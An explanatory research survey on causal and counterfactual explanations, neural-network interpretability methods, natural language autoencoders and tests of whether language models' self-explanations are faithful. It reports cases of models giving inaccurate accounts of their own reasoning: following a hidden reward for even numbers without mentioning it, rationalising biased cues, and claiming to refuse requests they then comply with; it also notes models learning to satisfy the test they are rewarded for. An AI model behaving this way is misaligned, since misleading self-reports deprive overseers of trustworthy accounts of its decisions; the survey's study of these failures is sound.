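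König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, analyse when advice stops working because people follow it. In their example, a company uses a model to advise job applicants either to earn a master's degree in software engineering or to be more active on GitHub. Applicants can use programs to make daily commits automatically. If many do, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, and the next model will not use it. A degree should keep its value because studying for it teaches people to program. They prove that advice can stop working if it involves changing an effect of the outcome, or if effects of the outcome influence which advice people get. In their experiments, advice that targeted only causes of the outcome remained valid in a wide range of settings.

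A lender could also plan for people's reactions when it trains the model. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrain a model on the data that would result if applicants followed its advice, until the model stops changing. They tested this on partly simulated loan data and on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. After people had responded to the advice, these models had lower error than an ordinarily trained model, and the advantage grew with the strength of the response. But on the loan data, when the response was strong, the model kept changing under full retraining. The method also requires the causal graph, and lower error for the lender does not mean that more people became able to repay.

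### Models and explanations built on a causal graph

A model can also use the causal graph from the start. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) trains a separate model for each variable, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. To answer a what-if question, the user sets one variable to a new value and recalculates every variable downstream of it.

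Zapata Gonzalez tried this on a simulated factory, where batch size affected both energy use and the number of workers, but the number of workers had no effect on energy use. Ordinary models relied heavily on the number of workers. One of them, which searches for a formula that fits the data, had an error of 0.75% when it predicted energy use for new batches, but 42% when it predicted how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. With the causal graph, the same technique had errors of 0.14% and 0.34% on these two predictions.

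The gains were much smaller on four benchmark datasets. Errors on what-if questions were 104% to 109% with the graph and 112% to 116% without it. Always answering "zero" would give an error of exactly 100%, so neither kind of model was useful for those questions. For ordinary predictions, most models did about equally well with and without the graph. Zapata Gonzalez used the true graph throughout and did not test incorrect ones.

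*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a causal model to explain why a particular outcome occurred. It keeps the Shapley formula but defines v(S) as the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the variables in S had taken the values they have in a randomly chosen case. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass. Either alone would have wet it, but with neither it would have been dry. If the grass normally gets neither, each receives half of the credit. A variable that could not have affected the outcome gets zero, as advertising would in the renewal example.

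These scores are counterfactual, and Lee and colleagues point out that data almost never determine a causal model completely enough for the scores to be calculated exactly. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, they could give only a range for each score, even with data from interventions.

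## Testing explanations drawn from inside a neural network

Analysts usually have to guess part of the causal graph behind a disease or a customer's decision. With a neural network they have the whole graph, because the graph is the program, and they can set any number in it to any value and run the program again. But the variables inside a network are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so anyone who draws an explanation from them has to say what the numbers stand for.

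A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. These intermediate numbers are its activations. A language model has a separate list, often thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. Researchers examine activations mainly with three tools:

- A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that they train to predict a concept from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.
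- In ablation, they set some activations to zero or to their average and see how the output changes.
- In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Paris" after receiving activations from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the copied activations were enough to change the answer.

A probe only observes the network, while ablation and patching intervene in it.

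### Three claims about refusal

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports, following Pearl's three levels. The symbol h stands for the activations at one layer, h̃ for the values that replace them, and y for whether the model refuses.

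| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: h predicts refusal, so p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | Refusal can be read out from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: p(y \| do(h = h̃)) differs from p(y) | Changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: the model complied with prompt x₀, but y<sub>h←h̃</sub>(x₀) is a refusal | On this run, the change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

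A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with refusing. If a model refuses most questions about explosives, a probe that detects the topic will predict many refusals. An earlier layer may then be a confounder, passing information about the topic to the layer under study and influencing the refusal by another route. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe read a concept accurately, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Interventions can also mislead. Ablating a circuit, a set of components thought to carry out a task, may suppress a behaviour on the test prompts, yet the same circuit can prove brittle on different data.

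### Running the same input again

Joshi and colleagues also argue that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too strong for the claim in the last row of the table. Anyone with access to a network can run the same prompt again with the same weights and replace only h, whereas a doctor cannot repeat the same case with a patient. If the model picks its words partly at random, the tester can reuse the same random numbers. The second run then gives the counterfactual answer directly.

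People usually want to make a different claim, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". The second run shows the effect of replacing one list of numbers with another, but not whether the replacement makes the model recognise harm and changes nothing else. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and adds the difference to h. If the harmful requests were also ruder, the edit also adds rudeness, and the model may refuse because of that.

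Joshi and colleagues likewise point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those data cannot separate them. Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful would help, if someone could write them. So the warning is right about concepts, but the difficulty isn't limited to counterfactuals. "Recognising harm makes the model refuse more often" is a claim about interventions, and it depends just as much on what the edit changed.

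A tester can narrow down the possibilities by trying random edits of the same size, checking that the intended edit doesn't change unrelated behaviour, and repeating the test on prompts where rudeness and harm don't go together. An effect that persists through all three checks could still come from another concept that nobody thought to test.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested many places at once without correcting for those that would appear significant by chance.

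*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of result for an untrained version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were statistically significant before any correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

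Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. But a probe can also do well on a random network for reasons other than chance. Even random weights give each word its own pattern of numbers, so the word "terrible" changes a sentence's average in a recognizable way, and the probe can learn to associate that change with bad reviews. Its accuracy then comes from information in the words and from the probe's own training.

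The paper separates four failures that researchers tend to lump together:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analysis tests many hypotheses without correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence cannot single one out.
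- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher measures whether a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines the first and last of these problems. Ordinary statistical methods can address estimation error, and comparison with random networks can address much of the mismatch. Misspecification at least shows up as poor fit, but non-identifiability is harder to notice because each competing explanation looks successful by itself.

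### Two pathways to one answer

The paper's smallest example of non-identifiability is a network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to make it so.

To find out which components make up a circuit, researchers often set everything outside a proposed circuit to 0 and check whether the output stays the same.

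| Proposed circuit | Same output with the rest set to 0? | Right about X = 0 with A set to 1? | Right about X = 0 with B set to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits pass the common test. Choosing the smallest doesn't narrow them to one, since "A only" and "B only" are equally small and swapping A with B leaves the network unchanged. Ablating one component at a time is even more misleading. When either A or B is removed, the other takes over and the output stays the same, so neither seems to matter. Researchers have found the same behaviour in real language models and call it the hydra effect.

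The last two columns add interventions on single components. When X is 0 and we set A to 1, the real output becomes 1, but the "B only" explanation predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts every output correctly. Setting A to 1 is an example of activation patching, because A would be 1 on the other input.

This example is easy because we know where the two pathways are. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit the evidence. Here, someone who had run only the common test would report that A, B or both could be responsible.

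### Comparing a network with random ones

A null model is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism a researcher claims to have found. For neural networks it is cheap to make, because a program can replace the trained weights with random ones. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and record the score, T<sub>obs</sub>.
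3. Make B null networks with the same architecture and different random weights.
4. Run the whole analysis on each of them, training a new probe every time, and record the B scores.
5. Calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ T<sub>obs</sub>) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of B random networks do, p takes its smallest possible value, 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. The test limits false positives properly for any B, but a small B makes real differences harder to detect.

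Twenty networks are therefore just enough for one test at the 5% level. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers, with the threshold divided by 12 to correct for multiple tests, would require at least 239. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer networks because it involves only one test.

The choice of null model determines what the test can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a model first represents its tokens) and randomising the layers above them tests what those layers added. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations are related to the labels. Rotating the activations at random is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation and score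 the same.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers beat the random ones by more, and a larger sample might have made that difference significant. But the margin over guessing, which researchers would normally report, was poor evidence that training had produced a representation of sentiment.

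The second task was to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier research had found, and only those layers were more accurate than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves, since "table" is usually a noun, and random layers preserve that information.

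The third repeated a well-known experiment on whether language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, but that figure is large because results varied little among the random networks. The trained layers added some information about location, but much of it was already in the embeddings.

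Passing the test shows that a trained network contains more readable information than a random one. Showing that the network relies on this information requires an intervention. The test also does not rule out other explanations.

### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this statistical apparatus because they expect better methods to remove the failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the complexity of probes or comparing them with random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, introduced one at a time. Other researchers would treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function and leave causation out. That works for a claim such as "the activations correlate with sentiment", but not for "this component carries out this step", which predicts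 what changing the component will do.

Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that research should discover it. They need identifiability more than anyone, because they cannot determine which algorithm is real from evidence that fits several. The two-pathway example doesn't count against realism, since that network has a definite structure that researchers can find with the right interventions. Some researchers would choose among the remaining explanations by simplicity. This is reasonable when one explanation is simpler, but it doesn't help them choose between A and B.

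A more practical objection is that if a probe catches dangerous requests, its users may not care whether it has found the true mechanism. Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

According to the paper, a test of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty. This is right, and the pragmatist gives up little by accepting it. If a probe on a random network catches just as many dangerous requests, the trained network's activations contribute nothing, and a simple word-based filter might do the same job. But the pragmatist can reasonably ignore non-identifiability as long as the competing explanations lead to the same action. They may lead to different actions when the inputs change,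 which is when a safety tool matters most.

### Translating activations into text

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already named. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't need a list of concepts. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and describes it in English. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. The two models are trained to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

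Interest in such methods has grown because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months.

The training score does not measure whether a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this point. Verbalisers normally begin training on another model's plausible guesses about what an activation might contain. When the experimenters substituted entirely implausible guesses,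 the finished system reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

Evidence that a description is right must therefore come from elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions by editing them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line, before it had written any of the second, mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, however, and some of the lines were odd. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the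 edit may simply have made that word more likely.

Their second test avoids this problem. A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and doesn't mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to that token's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change, and all its answers were numbers. The edit included neither "odd" nor any number, so this is better evidence that the model relied on something close to what the description said. However, the edit could have worked by making the activations more negative in general. A stricter control would reverse an equally prominent but irrelevant word in the description.

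Evidence from outside the network has supported other claims. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

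Individual statements are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims. These findings concern statements about the text, which a reader can check, and don't measure how often statements about the model's plans or beliefs are wrong.

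A description can also be true but uninformative if the verbaliser merely restates the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partially tested for this with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They therefore did more than copy the text, but the verbaliser is itself a language model and might have guessed a word like "moon" from good enough hints.

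Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer ordinary training made descriptions of one model's unwritten mathematical reasoning less informative, even as reconstruction improved. Anthropic uses such descriptions when it audits models before release, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for general themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other methods.

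Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal what a model relied on. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A language model then tried to tell from the description alone whether the mark had influenced the answer. Its performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the verbaliser's training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite a related study in which several techniques for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about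 what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, no description of them could supply it. Removing the mark and rerunning the model tests its influence directly and takes only one extra run.

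## Testing the reasons a language model gives for its own answers

Rerunning a language model after a small change to its input can also test its self-explanations, the reasons it writes for its own answers. The model may write these before the answer, as a chain of thought that works through the problem, or afterwards, when a user asks why it gave that answer.

A language model generates an explanation of its answer as it generates any other text, and the explanation can sound right without naming what caused the answer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training scores each output separately, so nothing pushes a model's descriptions of its behaviour to agree with what it does. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, it answered that it would refuse them. But it complied when a user asked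 for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. A stated reason is therefore a hypothesis about the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by putting biasing cues in prompts. The models' written reasoning interpreted the evidence selectively to reach the suggested answer and didn't mention the cue.

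*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. One common test checks whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer. Another checks whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

### Influence and mention

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first test with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model must choose whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the tester inserts the word "secretly". Nothing else in the question has changed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the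 secrecy.

Formally, the tester inserts a factor Δ into a question x to make x′. The model answers y to the original and y′ to the edited question, and writes an explanation z′ for y′. The tester then records two things:

- Influence: I = 1 if y′ ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.
- Mention: M = 1 if z′ mentions Δ, and 0 otherwise.

The same kind of edit can show whether a classifier relies on a cue. The new part is comparing the result with what the model wrote. In an invented example, a tester makes 100 edits and gets these results:

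| | Factor mentioned | Factor not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Answer did not change | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The explanations mention 12 of the 30 factors that changed the model's answers (40%). Of the 26 factors they mention in total, 12 (46%) did so. A factor mentioned in an explanation therefore has slightly less than an even chance of having changed the answer.

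The 46% depends on how often the edits change the answer. These explanations mention 40% of the influential factors and 20% of the others. If only 16 of the 100 edits had changed the answer, and those two rates stayed the same, 28% of the named factors would be influential. A 16% rate is realistic. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues such as a professor's supposed opinion to exam questions, and one set of cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 16% of the time.

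Counting how often influence and mention agree would be a poor summary. They agree in 68 of the 100 cases here, but a model that never mentioned any inserted factor would score 70. Cheah and colleagues use the correlation between I and M:

φ = (12 × 56 − 18 × 14) / √(30 × 70 × 26 × 74) ≈ 0.21

This equals 1 if the explanations mention exactly the influential factors, and 0 if mentions have nothing to do with influence.

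The test can misjudge explanations. A factor that raises the probability of an answer from 60% to 95% without changing the answer has I = 0, so an explanation that correctly mentions it counts as wrong. An explanation can also pass while being wrong about everything except the inserted factor. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) covers more of the input by finding the concepts that affect the answer most and comparing them with the concepts in the explanation. But changing one concept at a time can create impossible cases, as with marginal Shapley values. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to breast cancer records and produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

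### Predicting answers to changed questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues used the second kind of test. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly changed question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed one. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If the explanation reveals how the model decides, the predictions should improve.

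The researchers paired real records that differed in at most two features, to keep the changed questions realistic. These records came from six datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. The researchers tested 18 models, including several among the strongest in January 2026, and used five language models as observers.

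Explanations from all 18 models raised the observers' average accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which removed about 35% of the errors (9.55/27.5).

Most of this benefit did not require self-knowledge. In one comparison, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors, while the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36%, so the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Explanations also reduced the observers' tendency to expect a different answer too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained only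 about 5 points from them.

The models' own explanations kept a small advantage in all five families, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. A simpler possibility is that a model uses the same beliefs about heart disease in its explanation and its answer, so the two may match even if it cannot observe its own workings.

In this study, an explanation is called highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model, although the observers may have been wrong about some of these cases even without the explanation. In the main example, a self-driving car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that a car should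 generally keep its course and not steer into people. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so an almost random choice between two bad options could have produced the contradiction. But Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma and also switched.

In general, explanations of the moral choices improved observers' predictions only slightly, removing 6% of their errors, compared with 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of these choices made predictions clearly worse.

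*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the other study that found a benefit, used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Hong and Roth changed the questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact. With explanations, a weaker language model acting as judge was about 31 points more accurate, and a stronger one about 15 points. These gains may be inflated, because part of them may come from the judges guessing more often. The judges could decline to guess, and declining probably counted as an error, since the weaker judge scored 40.5% on one type of question without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

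Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, using explanations written by GPT-4. With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be chance. Some participants had predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

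### Whether the tests suit language models

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues doubt that existing faithfulness tests suit self-explanations. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that generates its answers, so its explanations are unlikely to be real introspection. Most of their objections are to tests that edit the input and observe the output.

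The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so an answer may change after an edit for unrelated reasons. A tester can account for this by also rerunning the unedited question several times. Randomness also does not explain most of the failures in the prediction test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model, would have removed 78% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 36%.

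Even a trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can also change a model's answer, though nobody would expect the explanation to mention the comma. Trivial edits can therefore serve as a control. If adding a comma changes answers nearly as often as adding a word such as "secretly", the test is mostly measuring how sensitive the model is to small edits in general.

The third objection is harder to answer. Many tests delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. A model may still predict that a film review is positive after every word of praise is deleted, because it can draw on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. But the model may also have used the deleted words and had a second route to the same answer, like the network with two pathways. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker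 evidence about whether an explanation is faithful than a changed answer.

The paper sets aside, in a footnote, tests of whether explanations help observers predict a model, so it does not directly contradict the two studies that found a benefit. It argues that researchers should also judge explanations by whether they help people act, but acknowledges that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so some test of faithfulness is still needed.

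### Asking a model what would change its answer

Models do much worse when they have to say exactly what would change their own answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that rates a patient as high-risk and adds that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. To check such claims, they used questions with few enough features to collect each model's answer for every combination. The question of whether somebody earns more than $50,000 had 1,920 combinations of age and education. The full set of answers showed exactly which changes to the features would change each model's prediction.

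When the seven models could suggest any change, 97% of their suggestions on the income data changed the answer, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. When asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest possible house 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions on the income data changed the answer. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest working change 15% of the time. Unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures, since 91% of one model's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

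Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models do better at a similar task with text. They asked ten models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that the model's own classification would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between success and general ability. The results may differ because replacing "terrible" with "great" is easier than finding the age at which an income prediction changes. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits better matched human judgements of the evidence but were less likely to change the classification.

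Explanations can improve predictions despite these failures, because they can show which features matter without showing where the answer changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe an employee who both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted would leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet's on her low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. When the researchers changed her profile to give her a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay and Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five observers had correctly predicted both answers from the models' explanations. But GPT-5.2's explanation did not specify how many years at the company would be enough to change its answer.

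An explanation can help observers predict a model's answers even when it names the wrong feature. Suppose a model relies on age but attributes its answer to blood pressure. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so an observer who follows the explanation will often predict correctly on real records. Changing blood pressure alone would expose the mistake. A good result on the prediction test therefore supports using explanations to predict answers in similar cases, but the influence test is needed to show that a particular factor changed the answer.

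### Training models to give faithful reasons

Both tests can also be used to train models. Cheah and colleagues inserted either random words or somebody's opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C, into questions. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the model's answer, so a model that never mentioned them would receive only half of the possible reward. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely.

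The tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on new questions from the training datasets and on two datasets not used in training. The scores are correlations between influence and mention.

| Inserted factor | Model | Familiar datasets, before → after | New datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
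| Opinions | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinions | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

Training worked well on familiar datasets. For opinions it carried over to new datasets, fully for Qwen and partly for Llama, but for random words it hardly carried over at all. Transfer from one kind of factor to the other was also weak. Training on opinions raised Llama's score for random words from 0.05 to 0.18 and left Qwen's at 0.21. (The paper's text describes the 0.18 as transfer from random words to opinions, but its table shows the opposite.)

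Cheah and colleagues also trained models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted factor had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this on familiar data, but still did not mention the factor when they explained their answers.

The mention detector is a weak point because it looks for a particular word. Inserting "smilingly" into a question about whether a woman posing as a football player could be doing a photo shoot changed Qwen's answer from yes to maybe. The untrained model's explanation discussed "the idea of smiling" and received no reward, while a trained version's explanation repeated "smilingly" and received the full reward. In another case, a trained model answered that somebody giving directions would want to make sure they were accurate, but its explanation said the person would not worry about accuracy. The explanation still counted as faithful because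 it contained the inserted word, "tutorially". Some of the measured gain may therefore come from repeating words. Cheah and colleagues warn that they recorded which factors were influential before training and did not measure how far the models' answers changed afterwards.

Hase and Potts trained a model with a reward based on how well a second model could predict its answers. The second model reads the reasoning that the first one wrote for a question with a cue and predicts its answer without the cue, and the reward is higher if the prediction is right. They measured success as the square root of the product of two shares, the share of influences detected and the share of non-influences not mistaken for influences, which is √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.57 in the invented example. Training raised this measure by about 35 points on questions with cues. On more general changes to questions, prediction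 improved by only 2 points, and the gains did not extend to cues that argue against an answer. A trained model may still defer to the professor, because the training aims only to make its reasoning show this.

Training can make a model more consistent with its explanations by changing either the explanations or the behaviour, and Pres and colleagues tried both. When they trained the explanations to fit the behaviour, another model's success at using the stated rules to predict refusals on new requests rose from 36% to 92%. The failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5% when they instead trained the behaviour to fit the explanations. If a faithfulness score rises after training, readers should therefore check whether the explanations improved or the answers changed. A test is also better evidence if it was not used as the training reward, because a model can learn to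 satisfy the particular test it is rewarded for passing.

### Confidence in an explanation

When a model states high confidence, readers may infer that its reasons are probably the real ones. Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 tests this inference directly. The closest test is in an appendix by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who also had models rate their confidence as low, medium or high.

| Stated confidence | Share of cases | Observers' accuracy without → with explanation | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
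|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 67.4% → 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 58% | 68.6% → 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Low | 2% | 59.4% → 63.9% | 67.8% |

Explanations helped observers more when the model was more confident, even though its answers were not correct more often. Explanations from all eight proprietary models helped more at high confidence than at medium, but the smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. This result is suggestive but of little use for judging a single explanation, because observers who had read the explanation were right almost equally often at high and medium confidence, and the models rarely chose "low". The prompt also asked only for "confidence", next to the answer, so the models may have been rating their answers rather than their explanations.

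Most other work concerns a model's confidence in its answers rather than its explanations. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes earlier findings that stated confidence is often too high and can be inconsistent. For example, a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and, on a second try, a different one with 95%. *MetaFaith* (2025) offers prompts for making a model's wording match its confidence in its answer. Neither shows whether a model's stated confidence in an explanation is reliable, since a model can be rightly sure that a patient has heart disease and wrong about which feature led it to that answer. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers explanations for medical questions, but its method calculates uncertainty from outside the model and does not test the model's own statements of uncertainty.

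A simple, direct test would be to ask the model, after each explanation, how likely it is that removing the named factor would change its answer, then remove the factor and check whether the answer changes. If the model in the invented example gave 90% for each of the 26 factors it named, it would be badly overconfident, because removing them changed the answer in only 12 cases.

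## Measuring how much an explanation could vary

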